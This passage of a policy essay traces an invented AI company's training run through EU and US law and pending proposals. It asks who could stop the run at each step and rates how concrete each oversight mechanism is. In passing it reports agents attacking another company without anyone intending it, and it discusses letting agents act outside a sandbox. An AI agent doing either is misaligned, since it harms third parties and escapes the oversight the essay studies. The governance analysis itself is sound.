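The company does not need permission to sell access to the model in the European Union or the United States. The Commission can restrict the model if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act does not define that threshold as a probability. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If AI is the company's only business, the maximum fine would be $60 million, less than the $67 million it would cost to rent the chips for training. In the United States, the Commerce Department could try to use export controls, as it did against Fable 5, without having published a safety standard.

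Once customers have the model, the company must report serious incidents to the Commission. California's reporting duty does not apply. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI laboratories in October to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but no federal statute requires them to. American frontier-AI law would not require this company to tell the government anything at any stage, from its first chips in Texas to its customers' use of the model.

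### The same model under the fullest proposals

The two most detailed American bills with known thresholds, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would not cover the model because both start at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the model's developer earns more than $500 million from AI.

To see how far current proposals could reach, suppose that the strongest one at each step applied to the company.

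| Step | Proposal | Who must know | Who may say no | Standard | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Belfield's plan to tie chips to oversight | A regulator | The regulator, by limiting the company's chips | The company accepts inspections and submits a risk assessment | How many chips a company may have without oversight |
| Training | Amodei's outline for a federal law | Government agencies or licensed testers | The government | "Unacceptable risk" | How much risk that is, and how to estimate it for an unfinished model |
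| Internal use | SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, by setting safety standards | Standards that officials would write | The standards |
| Building the next model | SAFE AI Act | The government's testing centre | The centre, by requiring limits on growth | The limits that it requires | What to measure and how fast is too fast |
| Release | SAFE AI Act | The same evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | The same standards, and a judgement that the model is too dangerous | How much danger is too much |
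| Public use | Anthropic's framework | The evaluator and a government agency | The agency or a court | "Significant risk" of catastrophic harm, or a breach of procedure | How likely the harm must be |

Under these proposals, somebody outside the company could say no at every step. But the table combines proposals from different authors, and Congress is unlikely to adopt them all.

The SAFE AI Act covers the most steps. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. The centre could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A developer would be liable if its model attacked another company without anyone intending it to, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

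The company could complete almost eight consecutive training runs of this length in the 18 months before most of the Act took effect. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect first, so the government could halt a dangerous model well before it had written the standards for identifying dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act would also make the company wait for approval before release. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place, so California could still lower its own threshold if Congress set one too high.

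### Who can say no

Even with these powers, somebody would have to be willing and able to use them in time. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop it while that still makes a difference, and answer for failing to do so. They argue that nobody in frontier AI has all of these capacities. Companies build the models and make the decisions. Outside evaluators can examine the models and give warnings but cannot stop anything. Investors could make risk expensive but more often reward speed, and governments have power only within their borders.

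The invented company's chief executive can stop the training run on any day, but investors are waiting for the result. The company can carry on despite an auditor's objections. The European Commission can keep the model out of Europe, but engineers in Texas can still use it to build the next one.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start by publishing who holds each power. A satisfactory disclosure would include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never tested its stop should say so. Next, companies would sign contracts giving an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A common fund would pay the supervisor. The last step would be legislation, which is needed because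 a contract binds only those who sign it, and a company could withdraw just when a stop mattered most.

The plan to put evaluators inside AI companies is modeled on bank supervision, but it has a weakness: the evaluators would have much less power than bank supervisors. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, and can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product. An evaluator would have a desk at the company and the right to publish.

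They would also have each company publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose the invented company starts a new 69-day run as soon as the last one ends, and a proper review takes 90 days. The review of the first model would end three weeks after the second had finished training and work on a third had begun. Any fault the reviewers found might already be in two more models. Comparing the two times shows whether unanswered questions are accumulating, though Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a review longer than a training run does not prove that anything is wrong.

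The first step is small enough for one company to take next week, but the evidence that it would lead to the other steps is weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to quarantine, and found that almost all began as a single rule. But they chose the fifty, and such a list is unlikely to include single rules that led nowhere. Three of the researchers disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

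### How the main mechanisms rate

The ratings below are editorial judgements, not those of the cited authors. The concreteness scale runs from 1, a bare goal, to 4, a text that people can debate clause by clause. A mechanism scores below 4 if its text leaves the central test or number to be settled later. A mechanism is "drafted" if legislators have a text in front of them and "unwritten" otherwise, even if researchers have described the idea in detail.

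| Mechanism | Concreteness | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 4 | In force | California lists what it must cover, although developers choose their own danger levels |
| Incident reports | 4 | In force | The state laws list events and deadlines, but omit thefts that injure nobody |
| Yearly outside audit | 4 | In force in Illinois from 2028 | The law states who may audit and what they check |
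| Order restricting a model on sale | 4 | In force in the EU; drafted in the US | Both have procedures and penalties, but neither puts a number on the risk |
| Approval before release | 4 | Drafted | The MONITOR Act is a full bill |
| Government tests before internal use | 3 | Drafted | Officials would write the safety standards later |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | 2 | Drafted | The SAFE AI Act authorises limits without setting any |
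| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | 3 | Unwritten | Amodei suggests a number of days but does not define a much stronger model |
| Maximum acceptable risk | 2 | Unwritten | Evaluators know roughly what to multiply, but no bill sets a limit |
| Export licences for chips | 4 | In force | The rule specifies a quantity of computing power and who must apply |
| Location checks on exported chips | 3 | Drafted | The Chip Security Act leaves the method to the Commerce Department |
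| Chips only for developers that accept oversight | 3 | Unwritten | Belfield describes the procedure but not the number of chips |
| Records of what a chip has computed | 3 | Unwritten | Shavit's design is detailed but can't yet rule out forgeries |
| Inspections under a treaty | 2 | Unwritten | Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, and no agency could enforce one |

The proposals closest to becoming law are not always the most concrete. A draft bill includes a limit on the growth of capabilities, but that limit is vaguer than Shavit's hardware checks, which nobody has tried to make law. Legislators can give an agency a power without knowing how the agency would use it.

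The 2023 complaint no longer holds for reporting, audits and emergency orders, where proposals are now specific enough to debate clause by clause. It still largely holds for the pace of development and how much risk to accept.

### What is missing, and who could supply it

Missing definitions are the easiest gap to fill. Legislators could decide in a few weeks whether computation used to generate practice answers counts towards a threshold, or how much better a model must be before a waiting period starts. They could also give evaluators access to training logs, not just finished models. Some decisions remain after a law passes. California is still deciding how to implement SB 53 more than a year after enacting it, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that those decisions will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

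Authority takes longer to establish because somebody has to lose some freedom. Only Congress can give an American agency a general power to refuse a training run, and it also has to pay for staff who can assess one. The EU already has much of the authority it needs over models on sale, but the workload will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If the Commission had to review 200 models and each took one expert two months, the work would take that expert about 33 years. Authority across borders is harder still to establish, because the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors in.

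Better laws cannot create missing technology, though governments can pay for research. The lack of chips that keep trustworthy records of their computations matters more for a treaty between rival countries than for a government regulating its own companies.

Setting the missing standard of acceptable risk requires only a decision, not an invention or a new agency. Without a standard, two conscientious Commerce Secretaries could read the same report on the invented model and decide differently. Politicians have good reason to avoid naming a figure, since any number above zero looks like permission to kill people. But if they don't name one, the risk remains, and whoever is Commerce Secretary that year has to decide how much is acceptable, probably under pressure from the company and its customers.

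This is arguably the most serious gap for domestic law, because every power to block a model depends on filling it. Regulators could start without a number and build up precedents, as courts do with negligence. But the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so precedents would accumulate slowly, and a single bad decision could do great harm.

### Whether to leave the details open

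Some people would rather leave such gaps open than fill them badly. That is reasonable given California's compute threshold, which most of this year's Claude models fell below. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had warned that efficiency gains would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk.

If the threshold had fallen in step with the threefold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, it would have covered the invented model within a year of the law's enactment. But the threshold stays fixed until the legislature passes a new law.

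The number's precision also helps, because anyone can see that it is out of date. If the law had referred to "highly capable models", companies and officials could have disagreed for years about whether it still worked. Vague laws can cause lock-in too. Hashim, who worried that Anthropic's leaked draft would prevent stronger regulation later, objected to its weakness, not its detail. A bad rule lasts when it is hard to change, when it stops states from doing better, or when politicians consider the problem solved.

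Rosenbacke and colleagues have a different reason for not settling everything first. They think the debate stalls because people try to agree on too many details at once, and that a small first step would restart it. That is sensible advice for a voluntary disclosure, which a company can soon revise. It is riskier when giving officials the power to shut down a product, because a company needs to know in advance what would trigger an order and how to appeal, and the public needs to know that officials cannot use the power to do favours or punish companies.

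Legislators can therefore settle at once who decides, how quickly, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, because these rules will not become obsolete when training methods change. Tests and compute thresholds will, so officials should be able to tighten or loosen them without a new statute. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act in similar terms, as a floor for the states, one that can adapt as the technology changes.

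Officials may still neglect to update a threshold, especially if companies like the old one. A legislature could guard against this by making the threshold fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. If progress in efficiency slowed, developers of some harmless models would have to file paperwork until the regulator acted, but that would be a smaller problem than a law that no longer applied to the models it was written for.
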